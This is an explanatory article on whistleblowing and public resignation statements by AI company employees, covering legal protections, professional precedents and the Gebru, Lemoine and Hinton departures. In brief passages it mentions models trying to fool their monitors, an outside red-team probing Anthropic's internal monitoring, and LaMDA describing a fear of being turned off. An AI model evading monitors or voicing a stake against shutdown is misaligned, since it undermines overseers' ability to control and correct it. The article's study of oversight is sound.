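# Whistleblowing and public resignation statements by AI company employees

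## What counts as whistleblowing, and what a resignation statement is

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former worker discloses wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. A resignation statement is a public message in which a departing employee announces or explains their departure. The two can overlap. Since 2020, some AI company employees have made detailed accusations against their employers when resigning, while others have given very general warnings.

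Suppose two employees of the same company believe it is handling a powerful model dangerously. The first writes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The Office accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, and its staff can send follow-up questions to a secure inbox without learning who the sender is. The second employee resigns and posts a farewell letter on social media, as Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did in February 2026. Far more people will read the letter than the report, but none of them is responsible for responding to it, and they can't check its claims if it gives no details. The law protects the two acts to different degrees, and the company's contracts restrict them in different ways.

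### Who speaks, about what, and to whom

Scholars most often start from a definition in *Organizational Dissidence*, which the management researchers Near and Miceli (1985) based on earlier, less consistent ones. By this definition, an organisation's present or former members are whistleblowing when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to people or bodies who "may be able to effect action".

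The speaker must be a current or former member of the organisation, so someone who resigns before speaking can still count as a whistleblower. The speaker must also lack the authority to stop the practice directly. Some whistleblowers, such as internal auditors, report problems as part of their job, but they can still face retaliation. Near and Miceli mention a US Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after reporting a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. Safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position, since the company pays them to find problems.

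Some accounts of whistleblowing include people from outside the organisation they accuse. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. The sample includes two clear outsiders, Harry Markopolos and Erin Brockovich, but at least 90% of the whistleblowers in it worked for the organisation they accused.

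The subject of the disclosure is harder to define. Near and Miceli took their idea of legitimacy from the sociologist Max Weber. An act is legitimate if the organisation's members and society accept that the organisation has the authority to do it. They admit that this leaves much to the observer's judgement. It also lets them treat ordinary complaints, such as an employee's suggestion for improving something the organisation has every right to do, as a different kind of dissent.

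At an AI company, that line can be hard to draw. If the company promises to test a model for a dangerous ability and then skips the test, an employee who reports it is a whistleblower by any definition. If the company runs every test it promised and the employee thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, the complaint looks more like a political disagreement, however good the reasons for it. Many cases fall in between. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy, and plainly create a risk, without breaking any law. A definition that covers danger as well as wrongdoing therefore suits AI better than the 1985 wording.

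Some early writers counted people as whistleblowers only if they reported outside the organisation. Near and Miceli also counted internal complaints, because a report to anyone shows management that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and means to stop it. People often do both. De Maria (2008), in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, recounts how Susan Ray reported a nurse colleague's treatment of disturbed patients to the Canadian hospital where it happened, and went to the professional regulator when that failed. Beri and Baker found a similar shift in their sample, where half of the first reports and over 80% of the last ones went to someone outside the organisation.

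The press can count as a recipient, and so, presumably, can the readers of a social media post, who may include a legislator or an investigator. A vague farewell letter has an audience that could act, but it doesn't disclose a practice for them to act on.

### Leaving and speaking

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation lets them down in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and call for improvement, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some people in the organisation when they could leave. As Schoppa recounts in *Taking Voice Seriously*, economists had assumed that a dissatisfied customer either stopped buying or stayed "dumbly faithful". Hirschman replied that buyers worried about dangerous cars could also band together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones.

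Near and Miceli write that whistleblowing is a form of what Hirschman calls voice, or speaking up. When employees only leave, which he calls exit, management learns that something is wrong but not what. Employees who speak up can explain the reason.

An exit statement combines the two, since the resignation is exit and the published message is voice. The company can no longer fire the speaker, and a resignation attracts attention that a memo would not. But someone who has left loses access to new information and can no longer threaten to leave. Statements also differ in how much they disclose. The writer can describe a decision, when it was made and who made it, or report only a loss of confidence, which adds little to the fact of the resignation. Lawyers have a formal version of this second, less detailed kind, called a noisy withdrawal, in which they disown earlier work to signal a problem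 without revealing a client's secrets.

### Four kinds of speech

De Maria distinguishes whistleblowing from protest, and notes that either can take place inside an organisation or in public. For AI employees, it helps to distinguish between disclosing facts publicly, stating opinions publicly, and reporting to an authority.

| Kind of speech | What it reveals | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Particulars, including confidential ones, to people inside the company | Managers, compliance staff or the board, who can fix the problem or ignore it |
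| Report to an authority | Particulars, including confidential ones, to officials | An agency with power over the matter, which may be able to demand documents and impose penalties |
| Public disclosure of facts | Particulars to everybody, competitors included | The company, journalists, legislators, courts, and any agency that takes notice |
| Public statement of opinion | The speaker's judgement, with few or no particulars | Anyone can comment; hardly anyone can verify or act |

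Companies' policies sometimes allow employees to report concerns internally or to government agencies. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in its safety framework that employees could anonymously report breaches of the framework inside the company, and that they could raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such frameworks, gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" and marked it down for lack of detail.

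Christopher Wylie's account of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested millions of Facebook profiles, belongs in the third row. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law-review article first published in 2019, describes Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements. A series of federal inquiries followed his account.

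One person can use several of these routes, and outsiders may not know. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs a large whistleblower programme, generally does not comment on whether it has opened an investigation, according to its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). A public letter with little apparent substance is therefore no evidence of whether its writer has filed a full report elsewhere.

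### Retaliation, belief and contracts

Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for making a disclosure. Beri and Baker found it in 57–67% of their sample of 30 well-known cases, with the range reflecting incomplete records. Four of the 30 people received death threats. This sample cannot give a rate for whistleblowers in general, and it leaves out people who kept quiet.

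Fear of punishment is only one reason to keep quiet. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents named the prospect that a report would achieve something as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation.

Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation only against people who make a "protected disclosure". To qualify, the content of the report, the person who makes it and the person who receives it must all meet the law's conditions. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing laws tend to protect only reports that are on a suitable topic and go through an established channel, and that legislators must also decide whether to cover contractors. An employee who makes an honest and correct report to the wrong person may therefore have no protection.

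The employee usually needs a reasonable belief, meaning one that is sincere and sensible given the facts they knew, even if it proves wrong. If the reported hazard breaks no law, several US laws protect the report only when the employee reasonably believes the hazard is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines the version of this rule for employees of government contractors and notes that it is hard to apply to AI, because experts disagree about the risks and nobody can easily determine their nature or timing in advance. The paper describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover far more honest warnings about uncertain dangers, but also more mistaken ones, which would harm companies.

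A confidentiality agreement (also called a nondisclosure agreement) is a promise not to reveal a company's non-public information. Companies have ordinary reasons to want one, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping their models secure. However, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from acting to stop a person from contacting the agency, regardless of the terms of an employment contract. The rule does not cover newspaper interviews, and someone who gives information only to the press cannot collect an SEC award.

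A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, and it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. A former employee who writes "I no longer trust the leadership" in an exit statement has not broken a confidentiality agreement, because those words reveal no secret, but has probably broken a non-disparagement agreement.

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, or share-like units, that they earn in stages over several years. The portion an employee has already earned is called vested equity. Because a private company's shares are not traded on a stock exchange, holders may depend on the company for a chance to sell them. Control over vested equity therefore gives the company leverage over employees even after they leave.

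### What makes a report actionable

A report is actionable if it has enough detail for the recipient to check it and respond. The SEC's *Form TCR*, which people use to submit tips, is a good guide to how much detail is needed, because the SEC handles tips regularly. The form's main questions reduce to five fields, which apply to AI with little change. The example in the right-hand column is invented.

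| Field | What the SEC asks for | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| What | All the facts that bear on the alleged violation | Engineers switched off the monitoring of a coding agent |
| Who | The name and type of the person or company | The company, and the manager who approved the change |
| When | The date the conduct began | The day of the change, and whether it is still in force |
| Evidence | Supporting materials, the location of any others, and how the reporter obtained the information | The reporter saw the change log, and can tell officials where the company keeps it |
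| Rule or harm | Why the facts amount to a breach of securities law | A published promise to monitor the agent, or the damage it could do unmonitored |

For the evidence field, a reporter can tell investigators where a document is and does not have to remove it from the workplace. The SEC also asks whether and when an insider has already reported the matter within the company, and anyone seeking an award must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. The agency estimates that the form takes an hour and a half on average. For complaints from the general public under the AI Act, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires less: the country where the incident occurred, a detailed description of the alleged infringement, and the complainant's identity.

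SEC staff review every tip and are more likely to pass one to investigators if it is specific, credible and timely, for instance if it names the people involved or points to non-public documents. They have to turn away tips about matters outside securities law, which would include most AI hazards unless the company had misled investors about them.

The form fits reports of past conduct more easily than forecasts, and many AI warnings are forecasts. But the SEC accepts tips about violations that are "about to occur", and an employee can make a warning about the future specific by naming the model, the planned release date and the test that the company has not run.

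### Why insiders matter in AI

Outsiders can learn little about an AI system that a company uses only internally. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all examine it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that internal systems don't get this outside scrutiny, although they may be more powerful and have fewer safeguards. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let a model change code or start training another model. Nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, but Kwon and Casper reviewed the main American and European rules for advanced AI enacted or proposed in 2025 and concluded that AI regulators could not reliably find out for themselves which internal systems existed or what they were doing.

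Published information fills only part of the gap. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks, and add that outsiders often cannot judge how rigorous or independent a company's pre-release testing was. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies should disclose about their internal models, including how long the models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. An engineer on the relevant team could provide some of this information from memory.

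AI companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. When a company doesn't invite outsiders in, its employees may be the only people who know about a weakness.

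## How older professions handle resignation over a concern

Engineers, lawyers, company directors and auditors had to decide whether to resign or speak out over a concern long before AI researchers did. Philosophers proposed criteria for when an employee should go public. Regulators and professional bodies made rules about what some of these professionals, or the companies they leave, must disclose.

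### When an employee may, or must, go public

The best-known criteria come from the American philosopher Richard De George. He set them out in 1981 while discussing the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George wanted to know what Ford's engineers owed the public. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his answer, which begins with three conditions under which workers in large corporations may go public about a product's safety:

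1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The workers have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty only if two more conditions hold:

4. The worker has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the worker is right and the company's policy is wrong.
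5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

De George assumes that employees owe their employer some loyalty, so speaking out needs a justification, such as preventing a great enough harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, a duty to speak out requires a stronger case than a permission does, because whistleblowers often suffer for what they do and nobody has to make a huge sacrifice for a disclosure that will probably fail. After Tyler Shultz told a state regulator that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving people about its products, he and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars fighting off the company's lawyers. Some philosophers reject De George's assumption because they see a job as only an exchange of labour for money, with no loyalty owed.

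A serious objection to requiring documented evidence is that the company controls the documents. An engineer may have seen a failed test on a colleague's screen, or heard a manager tell staff to ignore it, but have nothing to show an impartial observer. The better a company hides a hazard, the less likely its employees are to have a duty to reveal it, which seems backwards. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives engineering students a softer version of this requirement, in which the employee must either have the evidence or be able to get it.

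De George has a partial answer. His evidence condition applies only to the duty to blow the whistle, so an engineer without documents may still speak. But this makes the permission very broad. Its three conditions assume the harm is real and don't specify how sure the employee must be, so a sincere person with a hunch could accuse a company of endangering lives as long as the board had heard the complaint first.

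In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro argue that people who disclose government secrets should disclose only what adequate evidence supports and nothing they know to be false. The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets a stricter standard, arguing that leakers of security secrets should first account for all the unintended consequences. Kumar and Santoro reply that nobody could do this, since people make every uncertain choice with partial information. By their standard, an employee needs material that would survive fact-checking but doesn't need to know everything. They also ask that a disclosure be as informative as possible for its audience, which counts against hints.

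The philosopher Michael Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity rather than harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, employees must speak out if they believe that their firm is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. This standard requires belief, whereas De George's requires documents. It might also seem to excuse anyone who resigns, since they no longer work for the firm.

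Hersh (2001), in the research review *Whistleblowers*, questions some managers' view that employees with ethical objections should simply leave. Hersh argues that resigning without disclosing the concern is unlikely to change the activity and may not even prevent retaliation, and that it remains an open question whether it ends the person's complicity. Resigning is also financially hard for people with debts or dependants.

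### Dissent, disloyalty and accusation

The philosopher Sissela Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuse that threatens the public. She argued that whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and that each creates its own obligation. Whistleblowers publicly disagree with an authority, so they should take care to get the facts right. They breach loyalty by turning on their colleagues, so they should try other routes first if there is time. They also accuse particular people, so they should treat those people fairly.

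Raising a concern internally first can backfire. Hersh cites a later warning by Bok that an "open door" policy, under which staff may bring any concern to management, becomes a trap if the people in charge planned the abuse. The TU Delft version of De George's criteria allows for this risk, since employees are asked to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and themselves.

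Accusation is the important element in a resignation letter. Bok held that an accusation must concern a concrete danger that is present or close at hand, not a gloomy forecast or a general sense of foreboding. A letter that reports only a loss of confidence expresses dissent, and perhaps disloyalty, but it doesn't accuse anyone of anything specific, so the managers avoid a public charge but have nothing to rebut.

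### The lawyer's noisy withdrawal

A lawyer who discovers that a client is using the lawyer's work to commit fraud must keep the client's secrets but stop helping. Resigning quietly satisfies both duties, but the fraud can continue. OPM Leasing, a computer-leasing company, had borrowed money against fraudulent leases. Its law firm resigned in 1980 without telling the firm that replaced it why, and OPM then used the new firm to obtain more fraudulent loans.

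The American Bar Association's model rules of 1983 left lawyers a way to signal a concern without disclosing it. The lawyer stops acting for the client, then notifies people who relied on the earlier work, such as a bank that is about to lend money on the strength of a legal opinion. The notice states that the lawyer has withdrawn and no longer stands behind the opinion, but gives no reason. The bank's own lawyers know that lawyers hardly ever disown an opinion, so they are likely to halt the loan and ask questions.

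Congress turned to lawyers' silence after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 ordered the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who represent public companies before it. In November 2002 the agency proposed a procedure that began inside the company and could end with a noisy withdrawal:

1. A lawyer who sees evidence of a serious violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, who must look into it.
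2. If the company doesn't respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer goes to the board or to a committee of independent directors.
3. If that fails too, and the violation is continuing or about to happen and is likely to do substantial financial harm, an outside lawyer must withdraw noisily.

*Proposed SEC Standards* (Simon, 2003) explained the proposal to New York lawyers. At the last stage, outside lawyers would have to withdraw citing "professional considerations," notify the SEC within one business day, and disown any document filed with the agency that they had helped prepare and now believed might be false or misleading. In-house lawyers could keep their jobs but would still have to disown the document.

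The phrase "professional considerations" reveals no secret, but SEC staff would have known that a lawyer who used it had found what looked like a serious violation, reported it to the top of the company and failed to get it addressed.

In January 2003 the SEC adopted the internal reporting steps but not the noisy withdrawal, which Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Under Attorney Conduct Provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2003) called the more controversial part. The SEC asked for further comments and proposed an alternative under which the lawyer would withdraw and notify only the company, which would have to announce the withdrawal publicly within two business days. If the company didn't, the lawyer could tell the SEC.

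Academics mostly supported compulsory noisy withdrawal, and practising lawyers mostly opposed it or had doubts. The consumer group Public Citizen told the SEC that the plan was fully compatible with traditional and evolving views of a lawyer's duty to keep confidences. The American Bar Association disagreed in an April 2003 letter, cited in *Sarbanes-Oxley 307* (Moser and Keller, 2004), arguing that the internal reporting rules should be effective by themselves, so the harm from compulsory withdrawal was unwarranted. Opponents mainly feared that executives would stop confiding in lawyers who might have to alert the regulator, and that companies would then lose advice that could stop a fraud early.

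The SEC never adopted either version. Its final rules allow lawyers to reveal a client's confidential information to the agency to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial injury, but they don't require it.

### Directors and auditors

The SEC does require disclosure when a director of a public company resigns over a disagreement. Public companies must report certain events on a document called Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and Item 5.02 of the form covers departing directors. The procedure has four steps:

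1. A director resigns, or refuses to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement.
2. The company files a report with the date, the director's committee positions and a brief description of the circumstances.
3. If the director has written to the company about those circumstances, the company must attach the letter.
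4. The company gives the director a copy of its report by the day it files. The director may then write back to confirm or dispute the account, and the company must file that letter within two business days of receiving it.

When a director leaves for any other reason, the company only has to report the departure and its date. Before 2004, a company had to disclose a disagreement only if the director described it in a letter and asked for disclosure.

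An early test of the newer rule came in May 2006, when Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist on Hewlett-Packard's board, resigned in anger over the company's investigation of boardroom leaks. Hewlett-Packard reported the resignation without giving a reason because it had concluded that Perkins had quarrelled with the chairman, not with the company. The SEC found in 2007 that this omission broke the rule. Hewlett-Packard settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no fine.

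A director can avoid the procedure by keeping the disagreement private and citing other commitments as the reason for leaving, because the company has to report only disagreements its executives know about. The rule also doesn't cover ordinary employees. A public company must report that its chief executive or finance chief has left, though not why, but it doesn't have to report a safety researcher's departure.

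Investors depend on auditors to check a company's accounts, so Item 4.01 of the same form requires more when an auditor leaves. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the last two financial years and the months since, even if it was later settled. This applies only to disagreements that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if they had not been resolved. The company must also report certain warnings from the auditor, such as that the auditor can no longer rely on what management says.

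The company then shows this account to the former auditor and asks for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The company must file the letter within ten business days of its own report. If there was a disagreement or a warning, it must also disclose whether it has allowed the old auditor to answer the new auditor's questions fully, a conversation that never properly took place at OPM Leasing.

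These arrangements let people communicate a lot in few words. If an auditor rejects the company's account in a one-sentence letter, SEC staff know which company to examine and roughly what to look for. If a director resigns with a short note about "policies", the company has to explain the disagreement, and investors can compare its explanation with the director's. Each of these signals reaches someone with a duty or a strong financial reason to respond. Rules or professional custom have already established what the signals mean, whereas an AI researcher's farewell letter has no such agreed meaning.

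### What directors' resignations have revealed

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied outside directors (those who are not also company executives) who resigned publicly. About half said they were too busy, and the other half criticised the company. The critics tended to be retired finance professionals leaving companies that had weak boards and had used accounting choices to make profits look better. So the public criticism tended to be about companies where outsiders could find signs of a problem in the accounts. Retired people also have less to lose by making enemies, and directors with careers to protect may have had the same worries but kept quiet.

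Even a departure without a stated reason can be informative. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, looked at companies that independent directors had left unexpectedly. These companies went on to have worse share returns and operating results, and they were more likely to restate their accounts and to face lawsuits for securities fraud. Because these findings are averages over many companies, a surprising resignation gives an investor a reason to look harder at a company, but it doesn't show whether anything is wrong there or what the problem is.

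### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The 30 cases that Beri and Baker sampled give more detail on whistleblowers outside the boardroom. They drew the sample from lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). Just over half involve businesses, and nearly all the rest involve governments.

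The researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case. They read interviews, news reports and some academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and how the person reported it. Where a result is a range, the lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the upper figure also counts every unclear case.

| What Beri and Baker coded | Share of the 30 cases |
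|---|---|
| Moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Deterrent: fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Deterrent: social cost | 47–77% |
| Insider who reported while still employed | At least 77% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Suffered unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
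| Career benefited | 17–30% |

The figure for moral motives may be too high, since whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what the person stood to gain. They also cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, even though they had brought lawsuits that could pay them a share of the money recovered. Motives were often mixed, and a third of the sample of 30 apparently also held a grudge.

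The figure for financial motives is weak evidence about whether rewards work, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid a reward. The low figure for anonymity probably reflects the source of the cases, because people who stay anonymous seldom become famous. Of the four who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

Most people in the sample reported their concerns while still employed and left later, if at all. An employee who resigns and then publishes a warning reverses that order. The sample can't show whether resigning first is safer, because few people in it waited until they had left to speak, and Beri and Baker had no matched comparison group.

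Selection is the larger problem, because the lists leave out people who kept quiet and people who reported but changed nothing. Beri and Baker recorded what they could about silent colleagues, but their records were too patchy to publish. The data therefore can't establish why some employees speak up and others don't, or what makes a report succeed. Almost three quarters of the cases are American, and the National Security Agency appears three times. With only 30 cases, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points even if the sample were perfectly representative.

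## The first AI departures and the protection US law gave them, 2020 to 2023

Three departures from Google between 2020 and 2023 made resigning and speaking out a practical question for AI researchers. Google said Timnit Gebru had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Google fired Blake Lemoine after he published conversations with a chatbot he believed was sentient. Geoffrey Hinton left on friendly terms so he could talk about the dangers of AI. US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, which was not the main concern of any of the three.

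### Timnit Gebru, December 2020

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was already well known for research showing that facial recognition worked worse on women and people of colour. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Google's search engine relied on one of these models.

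The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author, gave journalists a draft. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft described four main risks. Training the models used a lot of energy and money. Their training data was likely to contain racist and sexist language and was too large for anyone to audit. The models also drew research away from systems that might actually understand language, and their fluent text could easily fool people.

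Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full the emails in which the two sides gave their accounts of what happened next. Gebru told an internal mailing list that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comments and had told Google's public relations and policy staff about it before writing it. Her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. She could hear the criticisms read aloud from a confidential document but couldn't find out who had made them. In the same email, she urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody was accountable for the results, and to look for ways to pressure Google's leaders from outside.

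Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted and their exact feedback, and had said she would otherwise leave and arrange an end date. Google accepted what it regarded as her resignation.

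Gebru replied that she hadn't resigned. She had set out conditions and expected to discuss them after her holiday, but Google cut off her email account before she returned. Even if she had offered to leave, as Dean wrote, Google chose to make her departure immediate. Its stated reason, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, was that parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

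Other researchers questioned Dean's criticism of the paper. The draft cited 128 works, including some on reducing the models' costs and biases, and argued that these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

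Gebru's account of the review included a date and an order, and identified the people who gave it, so others could check it. But the risks in the paper were not company secrets, and nobody claimed that building large language models was illegal. Federal discrimination law might have covered some of her complaints, because it protects employees who oppose discrimination at work. No whistleblower law gives researchers a right to publish a paper about the risks of their employer's products.

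### Blake Lemoine, June and July 2022

Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, a chatbot system, in autumn 2021 to test it for hateful or discriminatory language. Tiku (2022) reported in the *Washington Post* article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that he came to believe it was a person. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", which included a conversation in which the chatbot described a deep fear of being turned off. His submission drew on nine transcribed conversations, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*.

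Two senior managers looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he went to the press.

In a blog post quoted in City AM's *Google engineer put on paid leave after outing AI chatbot as ‘sentient’*, Lemoine wrote that Google was preparing to fire "yet another AI Ethicist" for caring too much about ethics. Google dismissed him in July. The company told Engadget that it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times, found his claims "wholly unfounded" and spent many months discussing them with him. It said it dismissed him for persistently violating its employment and data security policies.

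Lemoine provided more detail than most resignation letters do. He identified the system and the company, described his tests and released the conversations he relied on. AI researchers still rejected his conclusion almost unanimously, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022). The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that LaMDA had learned from transcripts of human dialogue, so it could imitate people convincingly without having feelings.

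When Tiku first asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that it had said what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. She then phrased her messages as he advised, and the conversation flowed. If LaMDA's answers depended so heavily on how people addressed it, its claims to be a person were poor evidence that it was one.

Margaret Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru until Google fired her too. She used to introduce Lemoine to new colleagues as "Google's conscience", but when she read a shortened version of his document, she also saw a computer program and not a person. Lemoine was sincere and gave detailed evidence, which let other people examine his claim and conclude that he was wrong.

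### Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI systems, left Google at 75. He said in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) that he left so he could discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied leaving to criticise the company and said it had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton's warnings concerned the whole field. He expected fake images and text to leave people unable to tell what was true, and he feared that AI would replace workers. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He wanted scientists to stop scaling up AI until they knew whether they could control it. Dean thanked Hinton for his work and said Google was committed to a responsible approach.

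Hinton wasn't a whistleblower in the sense used here, because he didn't disclose a practice at Google. He said he had no complaint about the company, so readers didn't have to guess whether his general warning meant he was hinting at a problem there. He also didn't need legal protection to give his opinion of the field, since he had already left and wasn't revealing secrets.

### Who is covered, for what, and when they tell whom

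US employers can normally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, and each has its own conditions. Seven general laws and rules matter most to AI employees, and all still apply.

| Law | Who it covers | What the report must concern | Who must receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies, and of certain subsidiaries and contractors | Certain kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator |
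| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of listed or private companies | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (2011) | Anyone contacting the SEC, including staff of private companies | A possible breach of securities law | SEC staff |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A breach of any statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it |
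| New York Labor Law 740, as amended in 2022 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in New York | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Anyone who reveals a trade secret in a report | A suspected breach of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence |
| National Labor Relations Act (1935) | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Pay and working conditions, raised with or on behalf of colleagues | Colleagues, a union, officials or the public |

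### Fraud and the securities laws

Congress added whistleblower protection to Sarbanes-Oxley after the Enron scandal. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that Congress did so partly because employees are often the only firsthand witnesses to complex securities fraud. The Court held that the act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. In principle, this could help staff at a private AI company that works for a listed one, but lower courts have generally read the ruling narrowly.

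The law set out in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of other federal laws against defrauding shareholders. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. An employee who wins can get their job back, with back pay, interest and legal costs. Employers can't use a contract to take away these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

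In disputes like Lemoine's, the employer usually gives another reason for the dismissal. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee only has to prove that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. California uses the same test for claims under section 1102.5. Neither rule helps employees whose reports the statutes don't cover.

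Dodd-Frank, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, lets employees sue directly in federal court, gives them more time to do so than Sarbanes-Oxley and allows them to recover double back pay. Paul Somers, a manager at the property company Digital Realty, tried to use it after reporting suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. He argued that Dodd-Frank covered his report because it referred to disclosures protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, which protected internal reports.

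The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in February 2018 because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The act still protects someone who reports both internally and to the SEC if the employer punishes them for the internal report. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), about 80% of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had reported internally first. The report also notes that the ruling likely gives employees a reason to skip the internal report and go directly to the SEC.

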